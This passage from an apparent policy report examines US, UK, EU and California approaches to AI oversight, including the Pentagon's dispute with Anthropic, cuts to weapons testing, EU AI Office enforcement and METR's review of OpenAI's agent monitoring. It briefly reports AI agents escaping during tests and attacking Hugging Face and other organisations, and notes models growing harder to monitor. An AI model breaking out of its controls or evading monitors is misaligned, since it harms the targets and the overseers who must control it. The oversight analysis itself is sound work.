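The CDAO must also arrange for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a main criterion. If a company released a model on March 1 and testers needed six weeks to find out how it handles classified maps, the deadline would pass on March 31 with the test unfinished. The CDAO would have to either miss its target or field the model before testing was complete. Hegseth told the office to report on speed every month. He also asked for measures of usage and effect on missions, but not of reliability,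 and made them the main basis for future funding.

The Pentagon was to include the words "any lawful use" in its contracts for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of company policies that limit lawful military applications. This demand led to its contract dispute with Anthropic. A company that thought its model too unreliable to choose targets could warn the Pentagon but could not use its contract to forbid this. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, its advice to contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expected tension between these terms and the safety limits AI companies normally set.

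### Why the department wants speed

The department has serious reasons to hurry. Before Maven, analysts worked sixteen-hour days watching drone footage for small signs of danger, and tired people miss things. If software can spot an ambush that a tired analyst would miss, delaying it a year for testing also causes deaths, although nobody will be able to identify the victims.

Stanley also argued that equipment bought by the old methods is obsolete when it arrives. AI companies raised more than $120 billion in 2025, far more than the Pentagon could match, so the Pentagon does better to use their products than to build its own. In Ukraine, cheap drones have changed the war within months. Stanley also pointed to Chinese spending on computing and to Iranian attacks on commercial data centres in the Gulf.

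The 30-day rule could improve safety in some cases. A newer model often makes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, and Hegseth wanted feedback from users "within days not years", which is a kind of testing. Such feedback works well for software that writes supply reports but badly for rare and deadly failures, because users in the field may not see one until it kills somebody.

### Military safety engineering

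The armed forces practised safety engineering long before chatbots raised safety concerns, because soldiers need equipment that works. The main American standard is MIL-STD-882. Under the 2012 edition, engineers list the ways a system could cause an accident and rate each by severity and likelihood. They then try to design the danger out, and turn to warnings and training only if they can't. Someone with the right authority must accept any remaining risk, and a representative of the users must also agree to risks at the two highest levels.

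The standard treats software separately, because nobody can estimate how often a program will fail in the way they can for a bolt. Engineers instead combine the severity of the accident with how much control the software has:

- If software steers an armed drone, nobody can step in before a crash, and the crash could kill people, it gets level 1, the strictest. Engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and then do in-depth safety testing.
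- If software only gives an operator information, and the operator does not have to act on it to prevent the accident, the same deadly outcome puts it at level 3, which demands less.

A large language model fits this scheme poorly. Its behaviour depends on weights that nobody wrote by hand, so reading the code reveals little about what it will do. Testing therefore matters more, but Task Force Lima had found that the techniques for testing these models were limited. This is a reason to take longer over the dangerous uses, but not over every use.

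MIL-STD-882 is also a department standard and not a law, so the Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive it.

The standard shows that a defence department can have strong reasons of its own for safety. But it mainly protects against accidents, and a missile system can pass every test and still make the world more dangerous. Military interests overlap most with AI safety on loss of control, which no commander wants. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026), writing from the National Defense University but not on its behalf, worry that rivalry can weaken even this interest. They argue that pressure to adopt AI quickly "can reduce institutional tolerance for deep evaluation". Some academics similarly argue that military adoption lowers safety thresholds.

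### The cuts to independent weapons testing

In 1983, after scandals that included rifles jamming in Vietnam, Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, because it did not always trust the armed forces to test their own weapons. The office checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. Task Force Lima named it as the CDAO's partner in keeping up with new ways to test generative AI.

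In May 2025 Hegseth cut the testing office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Hegseth said some of the work was redundant and the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office (2)* (2025). Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer, because the individual military services would keep testing.

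A year later, Congress's auditors were more concerned. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, some of it on weapons they did not understand. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults.

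According to the auditors' figures, cited in a letter from members of Congress to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while the number of weapons programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. That is almost six programmes per post, up from about two. By the end of July the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website.

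The Pentagon has requested $112.4 million for the testing office's account in 2027, a third of what it had in 2026. Yet the same budget would raise spending on testing science and technology from $305 million in 2025 to $3.8 billion. The department is evidently willing to pay for test equipment, but it has cut the staff who can tell Congress that a weapon failed.

These cuts affected all kinds of weapons, and Hegseth did not make them because of AI. They matter for AI because, although the Barrier Removal Board can't waive the operational testing that the law still requires for major weapons, a small enough staff can have much the same effect as a waiver.

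### Britain's defence ministry

The British Ministry of Defence wants AI for many of the same reasons as the Pentagon, and it also regards slow adoption as a danger. It opened a Defence AI Centre in 2022 to spread AI through its forces. In its 2025 defence review, the government promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors and weapons by 2027.

The ministry's written rules differ greatly from Hegseth's memorandum. A November 2024 directive on "dependable" AI makes named senior officers responsible for how their part of the ministry uses AI, and requires teams to assess risks throughout a system's life. Under a separate defence standard, contractors must supply a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. The Defence Safety Authority, which is part of the ministry but separate from the forces it regulates, can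 order unsafe activity to stop.

Britain's written rules don't prove that its military AI is safer. Britain has also had less to test, and a parliamentary committee complained in January 2025 of a gap between what the ministry said about AI and what it had done. But the comparison suggests that some of the American record comes with being a defence ministry. Both countries want military advantage soon, and under Biden, too, the CDAO spent far more on adopting AI than on its Responsible AI division. The Trump administration, however, chose to treat tests as obstacles and dismiss the independent testers. The Biden Pentagon, with its toolkit and embedded testers, was closer to the British approach.

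That should give some comfort to supporters of putting security agencies in charge of AI safety, but less than it seems. The Biden-era safeguards were mostly department policy, so a new secretary could use a six-page memorandum to order the CDAO to rewrite them. The weapons-testing office lost most of its civilian staff even though it was backed by statute. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for that office to do its job, but lawmakers also want AI deployed quickly. A draft of the 2027 defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee includes a section called "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework".

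## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

After Anthropic refused to accept the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars or limits government use of the supplier's products. No American company had received it before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). In this case, the government used a security power against safety limits that a developer had set for itself.

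### The two uses Anthropic excluded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon already had looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

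That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI allowed things that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Any manufacturer might make the point about reliability, but the argument about surveillance is partly a view of what the law ought to forbid.

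Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

The limits were also vague. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, offered Anthropic friendly advice that its red lines needed "some refinement". For example, people could disagree about whether an agency that buys location data on a million phones to find one spy is conducting mass surveillance.

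Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore more about whether a supplier could set limits beyond the law than about what the Pentagon planned to do.

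### The ultimatum

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but told the company to allow all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

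This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court. So Hegseth did threaten to use the act, but nothing in the court record suggests he went further. The California court thought the two threats contradicted each other, because a company essential to national security is not usually a danger to it. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a supplier you don't trust is dangerous because you depend on it.

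Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. The department wrote down its reasons afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the department's intelligence chief instead. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

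### What the government forbade

The government took four steps against Anthropic, and they differed in scope and in how they fared in court.

| Measure | What it forbade | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | California court ruled that agencies broke the law by carrying it out |
| Hegseth's announcement | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Government conceded that it had no basis in statute |
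| Designation under section 3252, a defence procurement law | Anthropic's products in national-security systems | California court set it aside |
| Designation under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chains | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors | Appeals court upheld it |

The formal designations were much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that a contractor could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. Under section 3252, a contractor could even use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a national-security system.

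But after the announcement, more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress sends challenges under the 2018 law straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In March the California court suspended the measures challenged there. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the separate designation under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals court described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war. Anthropic could not take new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies, according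 to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

The final rulings differ partly because the laws differ. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judge Lin, in California, held that this meant covert attacks, and that arguing openly about a contract did not qualify. The 2018 law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On September 25 Judges Katsas and Rao, the majority on a three-judge panel, held that this required no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252.

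The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic gave the California court undisputed evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government instead cited the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

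The appeals majority took the risk from future versions more seriously. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This is equally true of every other AI developer. In California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other developers because it had refused the contract term and lost the Pentagon's trust.

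Judge Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" referred to deliberate deception, not to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

The courts disagreed about free speech for reasons that the wording of the laws doesn't explain. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal, and Hegseth attacked the company for "arrogance". The appeals majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had similarly argued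 in March that a principled refusal "itself is not speech".

Each court has the better argument about a different part of the dispute. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term explains why it lost Pentagon work, but not why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude or why a company that makes boots for the army should not buy software from Anthropic.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open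 in November, and the designation, which the appeals court had upheld, remained in force.

### Whether security agencies kept using Anthropic's models

Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months while the department found a replacement, so the armed forces' use of Claude that spring was consistent with his order. It was still odd to demand continued service from a supplier he considered a threat.

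The reports about Mythos are harder to reconcile with the designation. Judge Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA began deploying the model in April, and noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it believed so dangerous. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose own designation was in force at the time. But she relied on press coverage for this point, and an intelligence agency may have good reason to study a powerful hacking model that it would not trust inside a weapon.

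The dispute also interrupted work at the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency whose scientists had tested Claude. According to the California court, the agency told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. The court did not specify whether the halted work included the tests of Claude's nuclear safeguards.

### The case for letting the government decide

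The government's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but Amodei is not elected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of something the armed forces depend on. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government.

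Suppose forty drones attack a base, and only software that fires without waiting for a person can respond fast enough. If the contract forbids this, the commander has to break it or telephone the supplier. By Michael's account, Anthropic proposed something close to the second option in December 2025, in which the Pentagon would call in real time to ask for an exception. A defence department would understandably find that intolerable.

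This is a good reason not to buy Claude, but it gives less support to the designation. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. At the appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply stop doing business with the company. The government's lawyer replied that the government had needed to act quickly (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The appeals majority gave a more practical answer, that contractors build Claude into their own products and checking every use would have been slow and expensive.

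The argument also depends on the law having kept up with AI. Congress could decide which kinds of AI surveillance to forbid, and that would be better than leaving the decision to a company. Until Congress acts, "any lawful use" may include uses that lawmakers have never considered, and a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits on them.

### Compulsion in both directions

In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report their safety test results. In 2026 Hegseth threatened to use it to make a developer drop its safety limits. Because the act serves the national defence, officials can use it for either purpose, depending on what they think defence requires. Those who support putting security agencies in charge of AI safety, and want the government to have this power, have to accept that a later official may use it to remove safety limits.

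The appeals ruling makes the problem worse. Suppose Anthropic discovers that Claude can help people make nerve gas, and trains the next version to refuse every question on the subject. A Pentagon chemist who works on antidotes then can't use it for that work. Anthropic has deliberately changed its product in a way that denies the Pentagon a function, and on the majority's reading its good intentions don't matter. The law might therefore allow the secretary to call this a supply-chain risk, though a sensible secretary would not.

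The EPA's power over CFCs was harder to use against its purpose. The agency could have enforced its limits weakly or granted too many exceptions, but a cap on production gave it no way to make DuPont produce more. How easily officials can use a power against its purpose therefore depends on both what Congress wrote that purpose to be and which agency holds the power.

Civil agencies did not protect Anthropic. The Treasury and the State Department carried out Trump's order within days, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civil safety regulator, turned down a request to use Claude on February 28. But the civil agencies' actions failed in court, while one of the Pentagon's two designations has survived. The appeals judges said in April that they were wary of interfering with military purchasing in wartime, a concern that would not help a housing agency defend a similar action.

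Anthropic has kept its restrictions despite the pressure, but it lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon still had access to AI, since OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break. In a memorandum to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

### What developers may stop telling the government

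Voluntary testing depends on companies being frank with officials, and the designation gives them reasons to be guarded. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without warning.

One of Michael's complaints shows how this could happen. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which press reports in the case identified as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop anything. Michael still cited the question as grounds for distrust. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon types into Claude, so asking is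 one of the few ways it can find out whether the model is working properly. A developer that has followed the case may avoid asking such questions.

So far the companies have kept sharing information with the government. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos in April, a month after the designation, and later gave government partners access to it. It also told the NSA that summer about progress that could help break encryption. Officials were eager to hear about these abilities, but they may be less welcoming when a company reports that its model is too unreliable for something they want to do. In January, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the limits Anthropic proposed and wrote that they came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, but the Pentagon then held those limits against the company.

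## Powers and access obtained without national-security ownership

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order an AI developer to hand over documents, open its model to inspection or take it off the European market. The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, belongs to its department for digital policy and has no defence or intelligence role. In the United States, California and the Federal Trade Commission have used civil law to demand information from developers, and a nonprofit gained extensive access to OpenAI by agreement alone. The argument for security ownership therefore has to rest on powers or access that bodies like these can't obtain.

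### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, require developers to document the models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have further duties if a model may pose "systemic risk", or large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main threshold in the American reporting rule of 2023.

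The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the systemic risks that developers must address, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, and loss of control. These risks cover much more than the hacking ability the NSA measures under Executive Order 14409.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that build on one another. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model whose developer went through the American process, is on sale in Europe, and the AI Office suspects it can shut down a hospital's network:

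1. The office asks the developer for its test results and other documents.
2. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate Heron or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer has to give them access, including to source code if they ask for it.
3. If they confirm the danger, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. As a last resort it can restrict Heron's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

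The developer can end the process early by offering a remedy, which the Commission can make legally binding. The European Union's *Article 92* lets the office skip the first step if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

The American testers who found the same fault in Heron had no power under the order to delay its release. But the European process doesn't require a developer to get approval before putting a model on sale, so the AI Office may learn of a danger only when hospitals are already exposed to it.

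The European Union's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, withholding information or refusing access. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. For one with a turnover of €100 million, it would be €15 million, because 3% is only €3 million.

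### When the powers took effect

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. Most leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and Christoph notes that the Commission had told companies that did not sign to expect more questions.

The enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, as originally scheduled, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirmed. By then the EU had amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed other rules. Those for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028.

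The amendments expanded the AI Office's supervision to many products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. In July the Commission adopted procedural rules for its evaluations, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). A draft of the rules had covered access to source code, model weights and the computers that run them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

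### First use of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. More than 30 companies received them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, found the requests more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

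The harder test came that summer, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models attacked three other organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily disclosed documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This shows why a regulator might want more than voluntary cooperation.

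The Commission's questions went well beyond hacking ability. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are questions about loss of control, and a civil office put them to two American companies under threat of a legal penalty.

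On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has so far only threatened to use its stronger powers. In September another spokesperson warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

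The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers disagree about how far this exemption reaches. Stanciuc's article mentions one way around it, which is to treat the escapes as evidence that the companies had assessed the risks of their internal research badly.

The companies' defence has two other weaknesses. First, the Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a working company is no longer confined to the laboratory, even though its developer never intended this. Second, one of the OpenAI models involved was its flagship, Sol, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Some customers had been using Sol since June, so an exemption for models that are not yet on sale fits that case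 poorly.

If the companies win this argument, the AI Office will have little power during some of the most dangerous stages of a model's development, including the period before it goes on sale, when it could already be capable of escaping from its developer.

### Staff and money

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, but only about 40 work in its safety unit. Virkkunen gave the European Parliament these figures after Anthropic announced Mythos, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. When enforcement began, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the two units need at least 200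 people.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's funding in 2025 at €46.5 million, or about $55 million. The article did not specify the period this covers, so the figure is only a rough guide. If it is a yearly sum, the office has several times as much money as the US Commerce Department's testing centre but less than the British institute. Not all of the money goes to safety, because the office also has to promote European AI and carry out more than a hundred tasks under the Act.

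The office has trouble hiring for reasons unrelated to its lack of a security mandate. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, recruits must be EU citizens, and hiring takes months. At least two of its staff left for the British institute in 2025. That institute is also a civilian body, but it can pay more and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

The office can draw on outside expertise. Its scientific panel has sixty independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and control of AI systems, advises the office on testing. Anthropic also offered the EU's civil cybersecurity agency access to Mythos before the compulsory powers began.

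### Doubts about enforcement

Voss belongs to the same political group as the Commission's president, but complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in Chinese). Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, so his complaint may be about how late the notice came.

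In an open letter to EU leaders, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, for example about how much computing power a company used. The AI Office has the legal right to check, but it is unclear whether its forty safety staff can do so for every leading model. So far there is no public record of the office forcing a developer to give it access for an evaluation.

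The Commission also has to weigh safety against other aims. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that fear of losing competitiveness slowed the Act, and that the Commission had not decided by late September whether to regulate more strictly when other countries might not follow. Fines on American technology companies have angered President Trump (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The subordination objection is about security agencies, but a civil regulator can also put safety second to economic growth or good relations with an ally.

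### California's SB 53

Most leading American AI developers have their headquarters in California. In September 2025 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

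These larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They include the risk that a model evades its developer's control. The companies must also publish a report when they release a new model. The law protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

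Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. They have 15 days to report, but if people are in imminent danger they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. This requirement covers models the public can't yet use, and it is doubtful whether the AI Act does.

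The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into a company and hurts nobody might fit neither description, so the developer might have no duty to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

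California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3%, or about $15 million. Companies write their own frameworks, so one that commits to more precautions takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. The law gives the state no power to test a model or stop its release.

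The Trump administration has tried to override state laws of this kind. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so an override depends on the courts or Congress. The draft Great American AI Act would override these laws, but most Democrats object to that provision. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so an override will be harder to pass from January.

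Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want a federal civil regulator instead. Their September 2026 bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At that top rate, the penalty for one violation would equal California's maximum after four days.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers and enforces competition law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

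The FTC didn't need a new AI law for this, because Congress had long ago given it the power to investigate "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a company tells customers that it tests its agents in sealed environments while its staff know the environments leak, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive even if the company meant no harm. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to prove that it causes substantial harm, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits do not outweigh it.

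Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A civil agency can therefore put pressure on a developer. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It typically negotiates or wins an order, and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it. Consumer law is also poorly suited to loss of control, since the victims of an escaped agent may not be the developer's customers.

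The FTC is also linked to the security agencies, because its chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. The subpoenas rest on civil authority, but the intelligence chief who heads that task force may have some influence over how the FTC uses what it learns.

### METR's access to OpenAI

METR is an American nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how well developers control them. In 2026 OpenAI let two researchers, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spend three weeks testing the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers found gaps in the system. METR's report, published on October 22, described the system as it stood on July 21.

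This access was unusual. The British institute, which also relies on voluntary access, mostly tests models that companies are about to release. METR and Redwood examined how a company monitors the agents working inside it, which bears much more directly on whether the developer would notice a loss of control. They did so without government authority, and their findings became public three months after the date they describe.

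OpenAI could agree to the terms or refuse them. METR had no legal right to enter, could not have compelled a rival to accept the same test, and could not order OpenAI to repair anything. A company that expects embarrassing findings can turn down the next request. The AI Office, by contrast, has a legal right to demand access but few people who could use it as well as these researchers did. The AI Act lets the office appoint independent experts, so in principle it could send a similar team into an unwilling company.

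### Secrets, speed and military systems

The AI Act requires developers to address nuclear risks, but the AI Office can't judge a warhead design. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and it decides who sees its secrets. If Anthropic told the office that American weapons scientists had tested Claude, the office could ask for a description of the tests but could not check the answers, and neither could California or the FTC.

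Civil procedure is also slow. The Commission may take about five months from the Hugging Face attack just to open a formal investigation, and models' hacking ability can double in that time. The Commission imposed no fines in its first year of enforcing a similar law against online platforms. By contrast, the Commerce Department's letter shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. But some of the delay in civil procedure comes from hearing the company's side and stating a legal basis, both of which the Commerce Department largely skipped.

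None of the civil bodies discussed here can supervise the military use of AI. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activities of the federal government, and the FTC has authority over businesses but not armed forces. The AI Office could still examine the commercial version of a model that an army also uses. If it made the developer fix a fault in that version, the army's version might be fixed too, but the Office could not find out whether it had been.

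## The case for and the case against, tested on the record

The table applies the five questions to each case. No security agency was in charge in the bottom three cases, and the others show what came with a security role.

| Case | Money | Expertise | Access to developers | Power to compel | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI after its renaming | No announced increase | A criminal misuse team, closer defence links | Voluntary, as before | None | Finding weaknesses in models |
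| US Commerce testing centre | Almost none so far | Cleared testers, arranged before the security mandate | Three more developers | None | Tests, with public reports mainly on Chinese models |
| NNSA tests of Claude | Not public | Nuclear weapons knowledge | Voluntary | Not used | A filter for nuclear questions |
| NSA under Order 14409 | No new money | Classified hacking tests | Voluntary, extent unknown | None in the order | Judging hacking ability |
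| BIS | None evident | Relied on the testing centre | Safety reports, later promises of early access | Strong, and used | Collecting reports, restricting two models |
| CDAO | Billions, with little visibly for assurance | Military testers and users | As a customer | Contract terms | Faster adoption |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | None | None | May discourage candour | Strong, and used | Penalising a developer that kept its own limits |
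| Ozone policy | $5.14 billion pledged | Industry engineers, open science | Company records | Production caps, taxes, prosecution | Phasing out chemicals |
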